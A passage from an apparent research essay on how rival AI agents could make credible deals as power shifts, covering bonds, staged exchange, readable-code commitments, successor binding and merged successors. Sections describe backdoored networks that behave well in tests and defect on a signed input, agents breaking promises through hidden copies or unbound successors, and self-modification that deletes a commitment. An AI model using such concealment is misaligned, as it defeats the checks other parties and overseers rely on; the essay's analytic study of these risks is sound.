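Another worry is that concessions lead to further demands, as Finland feared about its islands in 1939. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) studied two states that repeatedly divide territory, where each division affects their odds of winning a war in the next round. He found that the threatened side makes concessions rather than fighting at the outset, as long as the states can divide the territory as finely as they like and the odds change smoothly with the division. Under those conditions, there is always some demand small enough that conceding it is no worse than fighting.

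The result is peace by "salami tactics", in which one side takes the territory slice by slice. Suppose that each state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, that a war reduces each side's total payoff by 0.1, and that a payoff one round later counts for 0.9 as much. The state that makes the demands can then take an extra 0.001 of the territory each round. If it starts with half, it eliminates its rival after about 500 rounds without a war. The slices would be larger if war did more damage and smaller if the states were more patient.

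Whether this process stops depends on how sharply the odds respond to a small advantage. If an extra percentage point of territory adds only half a point to a state's chance of winning, the division in this example settles at 52 percent for the demanding state and 48 percent for its rival. If it adds two points, the outcome depends on whether the demanding state starts above or below 49 percent. It takes all the territory if it starts with 50 percent, but loses almost everything if it starts with 48 percent. Fearon showed that this pattern hardly depends on who makes the offers, provided that either side can fight in any round and territory keeps moving in one direction.

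If the prize is computing power, giving it to the declining agent both compensates that agent and transfers power to it. In the example, front-loading alone would be enough if taking the whole first prize raised A's later chance from 0.2 to 0.4. But if small advantages in computing power have large effects on the odds, a peaceful sequence of deals may end with one agent holding nearly everything. The agents would then avoid the losses from fighting, but the weaker one would not survive as an independent party.

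War returns in Fearon's model when a small concession sharply changes the odds of winning. His example is a river or mountain range, where taking the first strip of land on the far side brings a sudden military advantage. The side about to lose that strip would accept a small loss if its rival could commit to stopping there, but the rival can't. AI development could have a similar threshold. If a certain amount of computing power let its holder automate AI research, a rival might refuse to hand over even the last few chips needed to reach that amount.

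### Which AI assets an agent can hand over

Computer chips come closest to the resources in Chadefaux's model. They are physical and divisible, and an agent that gives them away no longer has them. Suppose that each agent's chance of winning equals its share of all chips, and that in round 2 A will have 20 and B 80. B can raise A's chance to 0.4 by giving it 20 chips, but would have to destroy 50 to get the same result. B therefore loses fewer chips by transferring them, although destruction may be easier for an outsider to confirm and does not give A more chips.

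A trained model is different because it is a file of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it behaves. B can send A a copy of its models and training data without losing its own, so sharing them can make A stronger but does not weaken B. This may still be enough for a deal. If a full copy of B's models and data, together with an equal number of chips, gave A a 0.5 chance in round 2, A would accept 0.9 of the first prize. The agents could not reverse such a deal, because even if A promised to delete its copy, nobody could be sure that no other copy existed.

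Giving up a model raises a similar problem of proof. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that a state would have to convince its rivals that its known systems either lack the dangerous capability or reliably refuse to use it, and that it has no other powerful systems hidden away. Confirming the second point could require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. Trained refusals offer little assurance by themselves, because anyone who holds the model's parameters can easily remove the refusals. A system could also help design a weapon or build an unrestricted successor, after which limits on the original would achieve little.

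Know-how is the hardest asset to give up. B can teach A what it knows, but B cannot forget it, or at least cannot prove that it has. Chadefaux replies that intangible strengths such as resolve and skill mostly work through material ones, making each weapon more effective but winning nothing without weapons. He suggests one possible formula for power, M^a × I^(1−a), where M is material capabilities, I is intangible ones, and a is the importance of the material part. Under such a formula, a state can always lower its power to the required level by giving up enough material.

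The sacrifice may be very large, however. Suppose an agent's strength is the square root of the product of its chips and its know-how, and its odds are proportional to its strength. To leave A a 0.4 chance, B must be no more than 1.5 times as strong as A. If B has four times A's know-how, it can keep about 56 percent as many chips as A. With a hundred times A's know-how, it can keep only about 2 percent as many. B would then have to give up almost all its hardware, and probably most of the benefit of being capable. A very skilled agent might also get around the limit by renting computing power or breaking into other people's machines.

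A transfer of chips looks workable if hardware is scarce and an outsider can count it, but much less so if an agent's advantage lies in ideas it can carry from one machine to another.

### Posting a bond

Under escrow, B keeps its strength but deposits assets with a third party, the custodian, and forfeits them if it breaks the deal. Under the original deal, which promises A 0.6 of the second prize, B gains 0.3 by fighting in round 2, so a bond worth more than 0.3 to B removes the incentive to fight. If A's second share is 0.5, the least it can accept, a bond of just over 0.2 is enough.

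The bond has to be larger if B might seize it back. If B recovers the bond with probability q, B expects to lose only 1 − q times its value by breaching. The bond must therefore exceed B's gain from a breach divided by 1 − q.

| B's chance of seizing the bond back | Bond needed if A's second share is 0.5 | Bond needed if A's second share is 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | more than 0.2 | more than 0.3 |
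| 0.5 | more than 0.4 | more than 0.6 |
| 0.8 | more than 1.0 | more than 1.5 |

The last row covers the case where B gets the bond back whenever it wins the fight against A. The bond then has to be worth more than B can expect to earn from both rounds of the deal, so a custodian whom B could overpower as easily as A adds little security.

The bond must also grow with the stakes. Suppose the agents agree that A will get 0.6 of the round 2 prize, and that prize turns out to be worth 10 instead of 1. If the losses from fighting stay the same, B gets 4 by keeping the deal and 7.9 by fighting. The bond now has to exceed 3.9, 13 times the original figure.

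B must own the bond before its power grows. It cannot pledge its future winnings, because once it is strong it can refuse to hand them over. In the example, A takes the whole first prize, so B's bond has to come from somewhere else. B could also simply give the asset to A. If the asset is worth 0.2 to both agents, a gift raises A's best credible total from 1.3 to 1.5, and B ends up with 0.5, the same as with a bond that it later gets back. Escrow helps most when the asset is worth a lot to B and little to A. It can also be useful when A could turn the asset into a weapon. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, compared such arrangements to the old practice of exchanging hostages, who were valuable mainly to the side that gave them up. He also pointed out that a contractor with no assets to lose in a lawsuit may be unable to get the contract.

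*Demonstrating Restraint* applies escrow to a state that may gain overwhelming power through AI. In its model, the state posts a bond and gets it back if it does not exploit its advantage. Rivals can safely refrain from attacking only if the bond is at least as large as the state's gain from dominating them. Aggressive and restrained states would both post a bond of that size to avoid an attack while they are still vulnerable. In the simplest version, rivals therefore can't infer the state's intentions from the bond, but they don't need to, because the bond makes aggression unprofitable.

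Burning money would not have the same effect. An aggressive state would gladly pay for its rivals' patience, since it has even more to gain from surviving until it is dominant. Once it has paid, the expense no longer affects its choice.

Deciding when to return the bond is one of the main difficulties. In the two-round example, B can get it back after the agents have divided the last prize. States have no last round, and a state that gets its bond back on a fixed date can attack the day after. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests bonds that stay in place indefinitely while their owner still benefits from them. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely to train and run models. If it attacked, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Another option is to return the bond only long after AI reaches a certain level,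 which would give rivals time to catch up or to negotiate a new international order.

Keeping chips abroad is attractive because the owner gives up little in normal times. But chips lose value as better ones appear, so the owner would have to keep sending new ones. The bond also does not cover what the owner has already gained from the chips. If the owner trained a model abroad and copied it home, it would still have the model after the host switched off the power. And the host could use its control to demand favours, which gives B a third party to worry about.

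The size of the bond is just as hard to choose. A bond that seems enormous today may be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests deposits that grow with the economy, or objects that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. Artefacts seem unlikely to restrain a state with world domination in reach, but the reasoning about scarcity is sound, because the bond keeps its value only if B will still want it when B is much richer.

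A powerful state might also take the bond back by force. If the custodian can destroy the assets as soon as it notices an attack, the aggressor has to strike the custodian and its victim at the same time, which is harder. *Demonstrating Restraint* also considers replacing the custodian with a machine, such as a switch that cuts power to military data centres when it detects a first strike. A machine may be harder to intimidate, but a rival might fool it into punishing an innocent owner, and a larger penalty would make a false alarm more harmful. The owner could also build new systems that the switch can't turn off.

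Bribing the custodian may be easier than forcing it. Schelling observed that a commitment to a third party holds only if the third party will not release the one who made it. Suppose B's bond is worth 0.3 and the custodian must destroy it after a breach. The custodian gains nothing from destroying it, so B could offer 0.1 to get it back. B's penalty is then 0.1 instead of 0.3, which is low enough that B breaks the deal. Schelling's remedy is a custodian whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. This works only while the custodian expects to need that reputation, and a custodian that expects B to dominate the world may care more about pleasing B.

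The last problem is that a bond is chosen to suit its owner's current goals. If new leaders or new training made the owner value domination more, the old bond might no longer deter it. In the model in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a rival holds back only if the chance of such a change is no greater than the rival's loss from fighting now divided by its loss from being dominated later. If being dominated would be ten times as bad for the rival as fighting now, it can tolerate at most a 10 percent chance. This limit may be hard to meet for AI agents whose developers often retrain them.

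### Handing over in steps

Two agents without a trustworthy custodian can each risk less by paying in stages. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives first might find that the other then refuses to give. If they split the gifts into many small contributions and take turns, neither risks more than one small contribution at a time. Each also has a reason not to cheat, because cheating ends an exchange that both want to continue.

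The weakness of paying in stages is the last step. Suppose two agents each hand over one asset in each of ten steps. Each asset is worth 0.1 to its owner and 0.15 to the recipient, so both agents gain 0.05 from every completed step. At the tenth step, the agent that moves second has already received the other's asset and gains 0.1 by keeping its own. The first mover expects this and does not deliver, so the tenth step fails. The agents therefore have no future exchange to protect at the ninth step, and it fails too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so the agents exchange nothing.

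The chain does not unravel this way if nobody knows which step will be last. Suppose that after each step another follows with probability w, and that cheating ends the exchange for good. An agent that cheats gains 0.1 now but loses 0.05 for each further step expected. The expected number of further steps is w/(1 − w), so honesty is at least as good as cheating if w is at least two thirds. Agents can also make the last steps so small that cheating is not worth the trouble, or keep some valuable business for after the exchange.

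Shifting power weakens all of these remedies. They work because each agent still wants something from the other, and B needs less from A as it grows. By round 2 of the example, A can threaten B only with a fight that B would probably win. If B is handing over chips, missing a delivery is therefore a serious risk for B only while A is still strong enough to attack. Small steps help solve the timing problem in Chadefaux's model, because B can match each handover to a small part of its growth. But B must complete the transfers that A relies on before A's threat stops deterring it.

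Small steps can also make cheating harder to punish. If B withheld something worth 0.01, A would not start a fight in which it would lose 0.1. Schelling noticed that a party facing one large threat can proceed in steps that each seem too small to justify carrying it out. His answer is to divide the punishment too, so that each small breach brings a small penalty. A could withhold one delivery for each one that B misses. This again works only if A has something left to withhold.

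Digital assets are harder to exchange in stages, because part of a file may be worthless until the rest arrives. Two agents that want to swap models could first exchange encrypted copies and then reveal the keys one bit at a time. Each bit halves the number of keys the recipient still has to try. However, either agent can stop early and find the remaining bits by trying every possibility. If B has about a thousand times A's computing power, it can work out ten more missing bits than A in the same time. The method therefore favours the agent with more computing power, which is likely to be the rising one.

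A result in cryptography also limits how fair such exchanges can be. In *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips When Half the Processors Are Faulty* (1986), Richard Cleve considered two parties who try to toss a fair coin by exchanging messages, without a trusted third party. At some point one party will know more than the other about the likely result, and it can stop if it dislikes that result. Cleve proved that at least one party can always bias the toss, and that this bias shrinks no faster than in proportion to one over the number of rounds. Using a hundred times as many rounds can reduce the guaranteed bias by a factor of about a hundred, but no finite number of rounds removes it.

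Powell's answer to an indivisible prize was a lottery with the same odds as a fight, but Cleve's result means that two distrustful agents cannot run a perfectly fair lottery by exchanging messages alone. Nor can they have a perfectly fair general method for swapping secrets, because they could use it to toss a fair coin. Still, a bias of one percent would rarely start a war between agents that would each lose a tenth of the prize by fighting. Cleve's setting also has no penalty for quitting. If each party posted a bond that it forfeited by stopping early, it could lose more than it gained by quitting, but someone or something would have to hold the bond.

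### Making the prize less valuable

Sometimes the parties can remove the temptation by damaging what they would fight over. Schelling mentions two countries that may have to destroy an island's usefulness to keep it out of military use. Liu and Wen, in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, developed a related idea for trade. In their model, a rising state can remove barriers that reduce the value of a shared market. If it removes them at once, the declining state may start a trade war to capture the larger market while it is still strong. If the rising state waits until power has shifted, the declining state has less to win by attacking, and a war would keep the barriers in place permanently.

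In the two-round example, suppose a barrier under B's control reduces each prize to two thirds of its value, and a fight in round 1 would make the barrier permanent. A then expects 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.1, or about 0.97, from attacking. If A keeps the peace, it can take the whole reduced prize in round 1. B removes the barrier in round 2, once it is the stronger party, and can credibly leave A 0.3 of the full second prize. A's total over the two rounds is then also about 0.97, so A is just willing to accept. B gets 0.7, more than the 0.3 it would expect if it removed the barrier immediately and A attacked.

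The arrangement prevents a war by making A's best alternative worse, and B benefits. The barrier destroys a third of a prize, while a fight over the full prizes would have destroyed only 0.2. A gets 0.97 instead of the 1.5 it could have expected from fighting without the barrier. Liu and Wen also found cases in which the rising state would rather remove the barrier and accept a war, because war losses are low compared with what the barrier destroys.

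Liu and Wen use the model to explain why trade between the United States and China grew peacefully for decades before the trade war of 2018. They say trade barriers restrained the United States until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, after which the market became more valuable and power shifted faster. The history fits the model but is weak evidence for it. Liu and Wen also say that the Cold War had earlier made a confrontation with China more damaging and that the shift in power had been smaller. Either could explain the peace without trade barriers.

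For AI agents, the equivalent would be an asset that loses much of its value if someone takes it by force, such as a data centre that needs B's cooperation to run well. A must believe that it could not restore the value after winning, and it is less likely to believe this as it gets better at engineering. The barrier also has to be in place before bargaining starts, because if A saw B building it, A would have a reason to attack before B finished.

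## Theory: commitments that other agents can read in source code

A bond makes B's promise believable by reducing what B would gain from breaking it. Software may allow A to check the promise more directly. If a program makes B's decisions and A can read it before round 1, A can check what B will do in round 2. B's temptation to break its promise would not matter if the program had no way to act on it.

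Most of the theory uses the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a simpler game than the two-round example. Two players choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting adds 1 to a player's payoff whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each instead of 2.

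### Programs that recognise their copies

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, let each player submit a program that reads the other player's program before choosing. One such program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea of comparing programs this way to a 1984 paper.

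The same trick works in the two-round example. Suppose each agent submits a program in round 1 that will act for it in both rounds. If the programs' texts match, they carry out the original deal, which gives A the whole first prize and 0.6 of the second. If the texts differ, the programs start a fight immediately. Submitting the agreed text gives A 1.6 and B 0.4, while submitting any other text causes a fight that gives them 1.5 and 0.3. Both agents therefore submit the agreed text, even though B would rather fight in round 2 if it could choose again.

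This equilibrium is fragile. Critch points out that adding a comment to one program makes the other defect, as does writing one in C++ and the other in Python. Two agents that negotiate beforehand can avoid this by agreeing on a single file. But B will probably want to update its software between rounds, and even a harmless update would break the match.

### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program bases its choice on what its opponent will do, however the opponent's code is written. Critch's version of FairBot searches for a mathematical proof of up to *k* characters that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

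Two FairBots cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. This is harder to see because each cooperates only after proving that the other will, which seems to mean that neither can start and both must defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems that can reason about their own proofs by coding them as numbers. Suppose such a system can prove that if a certain statement has a proof, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement.

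*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) shows how Löb's theorem applies to FairBots with unlimited time to search. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S had a proof, each FairBot would eventually find a proof that the other cooperates and would cooperate itself, making S true. The formal system can prove this from the two programs' source code. Löb's theorem then guarantees that S has a proof, so both FairBots cooperate.

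Löb's own argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then S is true". Suppose that L has a proof. Then the system can also prove that L has a proof, and combining this with L gives a proof of S. We assumed that if S has a proof, S is true. So if L has a proof, S is true. This is L itself, so we have proved L. Since L has a proof, S is true.

Real programs can't search forever, so Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. It applies even to two programs with quite different code, if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and each searches longer when its opponent's code is longer. The theorem guarantees that they cooperate if the search limit is high enough, but Levine lists how high it must be as an open problem. Until someone solves it, agents can't tell in advance whether they have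 enough computing power to use this method.

A program's behaviour can be surprising even when its source code is fully visible. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the FairBot design DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". The reverse design, CUPOD, cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. Two CUPODs with long enough searches defect against each other, even though the design sounds more trusting than DUPOC. This happens because Löb's theorem works just as well for the statement that both defect. CUPOD's behaviour also depends on its search limit. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates if it can search only 10 characters, since no proof is that short. With a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

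Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled the question in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* for a specific proof system that treats the two actions symmetrically. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC's code turns it into CUPOD, and the same swap turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. When the two programs meet, DUPOC's proof search therefore succeeds exactly when CUPOD's does, and the programs take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

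Duclaux and colleagues also put the theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. A few pairings remain unresolved because one program has to prove that another's search will fail, and that proof may be longer than the search limit allows. DUPOC might therefore defect against a program that is certain to cooperate. In a bargain between A and B, a similar failure could cause a fight even though B's promise was sound.

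### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running it. Two programs that did only this would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that usually simulates its opponent's play against it and copies the result, but with a small probability cooperates without running the simulation. If that probability is 1 percent, two such programs run about a hundred nested simulations on average before one of them cooperates without simulating further. Each program above it then copies this cooperation, so both players cooperate in the real game.

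The drawback is a small risk of exploitation. Oesterheld's program cooperates 1 percent of the time against a program that always defects. The defector gets 1.02 on average, still much less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that simulation-based programs respond the same way to any two opponents that act alike, even if their source code differs in comments or programming language. Oesterheld argues that simulation also needs less computation than proof. Critch and colleagues reply that a proof search could be faster if it first tried the statements most likely to resolve the circularity. The main drawback of simulation for A is that A would have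 to run B as B will be in round 2, which may take more computing power than A has.

### Which deals readable programs allow

Tennenholtz also proved that programs can support any outcome the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to hold its payoff down. In the two-round example, A can secure 1.5 and B can secure 0.3. If A takes the whole first prize, the agents can therefore agree on any second-round share for A between 0.5 and 0.7, whereas no deal was possible without readable programs.

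*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extended this result to outcomes that require a joint lottery. In one of its games, two players must each fight or give way. Each gets 2 if both fight and nothing if both give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Each gets 5 on average if they toss a single coin to decide who gives way, but the best equal average is 3.125 if they randomise separately. In the paper's scheme, each player's commitment includes a number between 0 and 1. The players add the two numbers, keep only the part after the decimal point and use it to pick the winner. If either player chooses its number at random, the other cannot affect the odds.

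The lottery works only if neither player sees the other's number before choosing its own. Cleve proved that exchanging messages cannot make such a lottery perfectly fair, but programs can at least treat a refusal to continue as a breach and start a fight.

Kalai and colleagues also show how to avoid commitments that contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the text of the other rather than on the resulting action. Either player may also decline to commit and play the original game, so the theorem does not depend on anyone forcing them to take part.

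Many deals become possible, so the agents must still settle on one. Kalai and colleagues expect that ordinary discussion will usually be enough, as when a buyer and seller sign the same contract in an estate agent's office. But A and B have opposing interests, since A does best with a second-round share of 0.7 and B with one of 0.5. If each submits a program that accepts only its favourite division, they fight over a surplus that both programs could have protected.

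### Sharing secrets on conditions

So far, each agent has known how strong the other is. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, consider agents that could avoid conflict by revealing private information but would be vulnerable afterwards. In their example, one country offers another a division of some territory without knowing whether the other's army is strong. The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover its weak point, and the first country could then attack it. A strong country therefore refuses inspection. If the first country thinks the other's army is probably weak, it offers too little and the two go to war.

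DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with a program that discloses the information only if the other side's program has committed to share its own information and carry out the agreed deal. An opponent that submits any other program learns nothing and faces punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support every achievable outcome that leaves each player no worse off than it would expect to be under that punishment. Earlier theorems had to exclude deals in which some player would gain by lying about its private information. Their theorem doesn't need that exclusion, because they assume that whatever a player discloses is verifiably true.

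This could let B get credit for a flaw in A's security without relying on an outside examiner. B could reveal the flaw to A's program after the program has committed not to repair it before the agents settle their shares. But the commitment must bind every part of A that learns about the flaw, because B loses its advantage if the program tells an engineer or another AI system that is not bound by it.

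### When programs see only part of each other

Most AI agents can't read each other's full code, and may know only how another agent behaved in some tests or which company built it. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this with eight simple programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program received a signal about which of the eight it was facing. The researchers defined transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent that the signal removes, from 0 for no information to 1 for certain identification. They also varied how cautious the programs were. A program with caution 0.8 cooperates only if it is at least 80 percent sure that its opponent is one it would cooperate with under full transparency.

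Full cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With caution 0.8 and signals about behaviour, every equilibrium led to mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but an equilibrium with full cooperation existed at 0.48. With caution 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for signals about behaviour and 0.07 for signals about code. For programs that required complete certainty, the threshold was full transparency.

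In simulations where more successful programs became more common, every population reached full cooperation once transparency was at or above the threshold. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so transparency made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it. The thresholds depend on the choice of eight programs and on an assumption about the unresolved proof lengths, so they are weak evidence of how much two real AI agents would need to know about each other.

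Another theorem from Duclaux and colleagues matters more for A and B. If each player can replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, the only stable outcomes (leaving aside random choices of program) are those of the original game without readable code. If only one player can do this, that player still does whatever serves it best given the other's action. In the two-round example, if B could change its program unnoticed, it would fight in round 2, so A would attack in round 1.

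### Whether the code still binds after power has shifted

In Tennenholtz's game, a computer runs exactly the programs that the players submitted. But if B is an AI agent that keeps developing, the system that acts in round 2 may not be the one that A read in round 1. B also gains a strong reason to change its code, because fighting in round 2 would give it 0.7 instead of 0.4.

A can accept the deal without being certain that B will keep it. A gets 1.6 if B keeps the deal, 1.1 if B breaks it and 1.5 by attacking immediately, so it should accept if the chance of a breach is at most 20 percent. If B offers a second-round share of 0.7 instead of 0.6, A can accept a breach risk of up to one third.

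B could breach the deal in at least four ways. It could edit its program, run a copy without the promise, use a system it never disclosed, or hand its resources to a successor that never signed. If each had an independent 5 percent chance, the total risk would be about 19 percent and A would accept the original deal. At 6 percent each, the total would be about 22 percent and A would attack.

The simplest case is self-modification, which B could rule out by running its program on hardware that prevents changes, with attestation to show A which program is running. But a program that cannot change also cannot improve, which is a serious drawback for an agent whose strength comes from improving. B might instead lock only the part of its code that carries out the deal. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests a similar limit on which parts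 of its own code a machine may rewrite.

A locked part still depends on inputs from the rest of the system. If the locked code gives A 0.6 of the prize B reports, and B reports half the prize's true value, A gets 0.3 of the true value. Leskelä raises this worry more generally in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, noting that an agent built from separate modules may be able to defect by misusing a module that is trustworthy by itself.

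B could also keep the promise in the program that A inspected and remove it from a copy. B gains from this only if the copy controls enough of B's strength. Suppose the copy has a chance *p* of beating A in round 2 and the original stays out of the fight. Breaking the deal is then worth *p* − 0.1 to B, compared with 0.4 from keeping it, so B gains if *p* is above 0.5. The agreement can therefore leave out some copies of B, as long as those copies together have no better than even odds of beating A.

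B might also have had a separate system all along. A could rule this out only by tracking B's computing power, as it would have to if B claimed to have given up a model. Reading the disclosed program would not be enough. Leskelä makes a similar point about an agent that redesigns itself to be easy to read. Others would need a lot of resources to check that it had not secretly changed something in its surroundings before the redesign.

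The hardest case is a successor that B's developers train from scratch and give control of B's computers and money. The old program could remain unchanged and honest, but it would no longer control anything A wants. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes the same problem for governments, whose officials and aims change after they make a promise. The promise is worth something to A only if it binds whichever system controls B's resources.

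### Binding every successor

One proposed answer is for each system to help build only successors that will keep the promise. B's program would hand over its resources only to a system that leaves A its 0.6 and applies the same condition to its own successors. A test for identical code would be useless because successors are supposed to be different, so the old system has to judge what the new one will do, even though the new one may be much more capable.

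*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as a general problem for agents that create more intelligent successors. The original agent designs its successor but may not be able to foresee the successor's choices. It can try to prove that the successor reasons correctly, meaning that everything the successor proves is true. But if both agents use the same rules of proof, Löb's theorem implies that the original agent could prove this only if those rules could prove every statement, including false ones. An agent therefore cannot give blanket approval even to a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

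Researchers have found partial ways around this obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency* discusses two constructions of an endless series of agents, each of which can justify activating the next without their reasoning power falling below a fixed level. Another option is to let the successor think but not act, so that the original agent can check each of its conclusions. That might suit a small contract, but it would waste much of the successor's ability.

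Testing successors, rather than proving things about them, also has limits. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) applies results on what computers can decide to the tests and automated reviewers that AI developers use. It argues that searching for a system that passes the tests does not avoid the difficulty if the process that proposes new systems can adapt to them. In the example, a more capable B might get better at producing successors that look faithful to A. These results do not show that verifying a successor is impossible, though, because checking that it will keep one specific promise is easier than checking that it will behave well in general.

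The agent also needs a reason to keep the promise when it improves itself. *The Self-Improvement Problem* describes Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will increase its expected payoff. In round 2, deleting the promise would raise B's expected payoff, so a Gödel machine would delete it. To prevent this, B would have to exclude the promise from the code it can rewrite, or value keeping the promise for its own sake.

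If no successor can remove a promise, nobody can correct it either. The agents might have described the prize wrongly, or A might use its share in a way that neither of them expected. B gains only 0.1 from the original deal compared with fighting in round 1, so a 5 percent chance of an uncorrectable mistake that lowers B's payoff by 2 would cancel that gain.

The agents could allow changes that both approve. This would let them fix mistakes that harm both, but A could demand something in return before agreeing to fix one that harms only B. It is harder to decide whether B's human developers should keep the power to retrain B or shut it down. If they keep it, they can also make B break the promise, so A has to trust them as well as the code. If they give it up, they lose an important protection against faults in B that have nothing to do with the deal. A bargain whose total surplus is 0.2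 may not justify losing that protection.

### Reading a promise in a neural network

The theorems describe short programs with clear rules, but modern AI systems depend on neural networks with huge numbers of parameters. Levine observes that even the engineers who build these systems often cannot follow their reasoning except by reading the text the systems produce as they work. Newer models can increasingly reason without producing such text. A could have a complete copy of B's parameters and still not know what B will do in round 2.

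A could test B's network on many simulated versions of round 2. But Duclaux and colleagues point out that if an observer sees a program's behaviour only on certain test inputs, the program's owner can change its behaviour on all other inputs unnoticed. Tests discourage this only if the program can't distinguish them from the real situation, and A may find it difficult to imitate a round in which B really is much stronger.

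Deliberate concealment makes the problem worse. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) shows how the maker of a model can hide a backdoor in it, which lets someone change the model's output by slightly changing the input. One method, which works for any model, uses digital signatures. The altered model behaves like the original unless its input contains a valid signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the two models differ. B's network could therefore leave A its 0.6 in every test, then fight when its maker sent a signed input.

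That guarantee covers observers who can only run the model. Someone who read its code might notice the part that checks signatures. But for certain simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues found backdoors that no efficient method can detect, even with the full network and its training data, again under cryptographic assumptions. They did not prove this for the large networks behind today's AI agents, but the result means that someone with full access to a network cannot always tell what its maker can make it do.

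In the method that resists full inspection, the maker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. A could therefore insist that both agents contribute to those numbers, as in the lottery of Kalai and colleagues, and that B prove it used them. Both steps would have to happen while B was training the network, so they cannot help with a network B has already built.

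Another defence removes backdoors without finding them. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser and other colleagues showed how to do this when the correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns. The simplest case is a linear rule, where the answer for an input *x* equals the answer for *x* + *r* minus the answer for *r*. A user can choose *r* at random and ask the model only about *x* + *r* and *r*, so an attacker's prepared input never reaches the model. A general bargaining strategy has no known pattern of this kind. A fixed rule such as "give A 0.6 of the prize" does, but the agents could write that rule in ordinary code instead of using a neural network.

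### Commitments that need less reading

Leskelä's classification of commitment methods includes several that do not require each agent to understand the other's code. One is an automatic device, such as a machine that transfers A's share on a fixed date. It can be simple enough for both agents to inspect, but it cannot represent complicated deals or adapt to events that its designers did not foresee. Leskelä warns of this with the example of nuclear deterrence, where unusual weather has contributed to mistaken near-launches. The agent that set up the device can also still act afterwards, and B might arrange the device's surroundings to prevent the transfer.

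The agents could also build an arbitrator, a much more powerful system that checks whether each of them intends to keep its promises. If they build it together, neither can easily bias it in secret. But nobody knows how much more powerful it would need to be. Biologists have mapped every connection between the 302 neurons of one worm and still cannot fully explain its behaviour. The arbitrator would also have to keep growing as B grew. If it used up more than A and B's surplus of 0.2, it would not be worth building.

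A network of agents that partly trust one another might take fewer resources. One agent might understand a second because they share components, and the second might trust a third because they have worked together. The second agent could then vouch for the other two. B could also delegate the deal to a new agent with different goals, trained openly for this purpose. But B would have to give that agent control of the second prize, and A would have to believe that B could not take it back.

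Reputation is the most familiar method and probably the weakest here. Agents that expect to trade again have a reason to keep their word, but Leskelä notes that almost any agent would behave honestly while the stakes are low. The more a final victory is worth, the less an agent needs its reputation afterwards, so A can infer little about round 2 from B's good record in earlier deals.

Leskelä suggests that commitment may become easier over time. Early AI systems might be too disorganised internally for others to read, while later ones might redesign themselves to be easier to read because transparency helps them make deals. That would come too late for A, which needs a promise it can check in round 1, before B can redesign itself.

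## Theory: replacing two agents with one jointly built successor

A promise written into B's source code helps A only if it also binds every later system that might control B's resources. A more drastic fix is for the two agents to build a merged successor with a mix of their goals. In round 1 they hand it everything they own and shut down, so by round 2 no agent is left that would gain by breaking the deal.

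### From trading to merging

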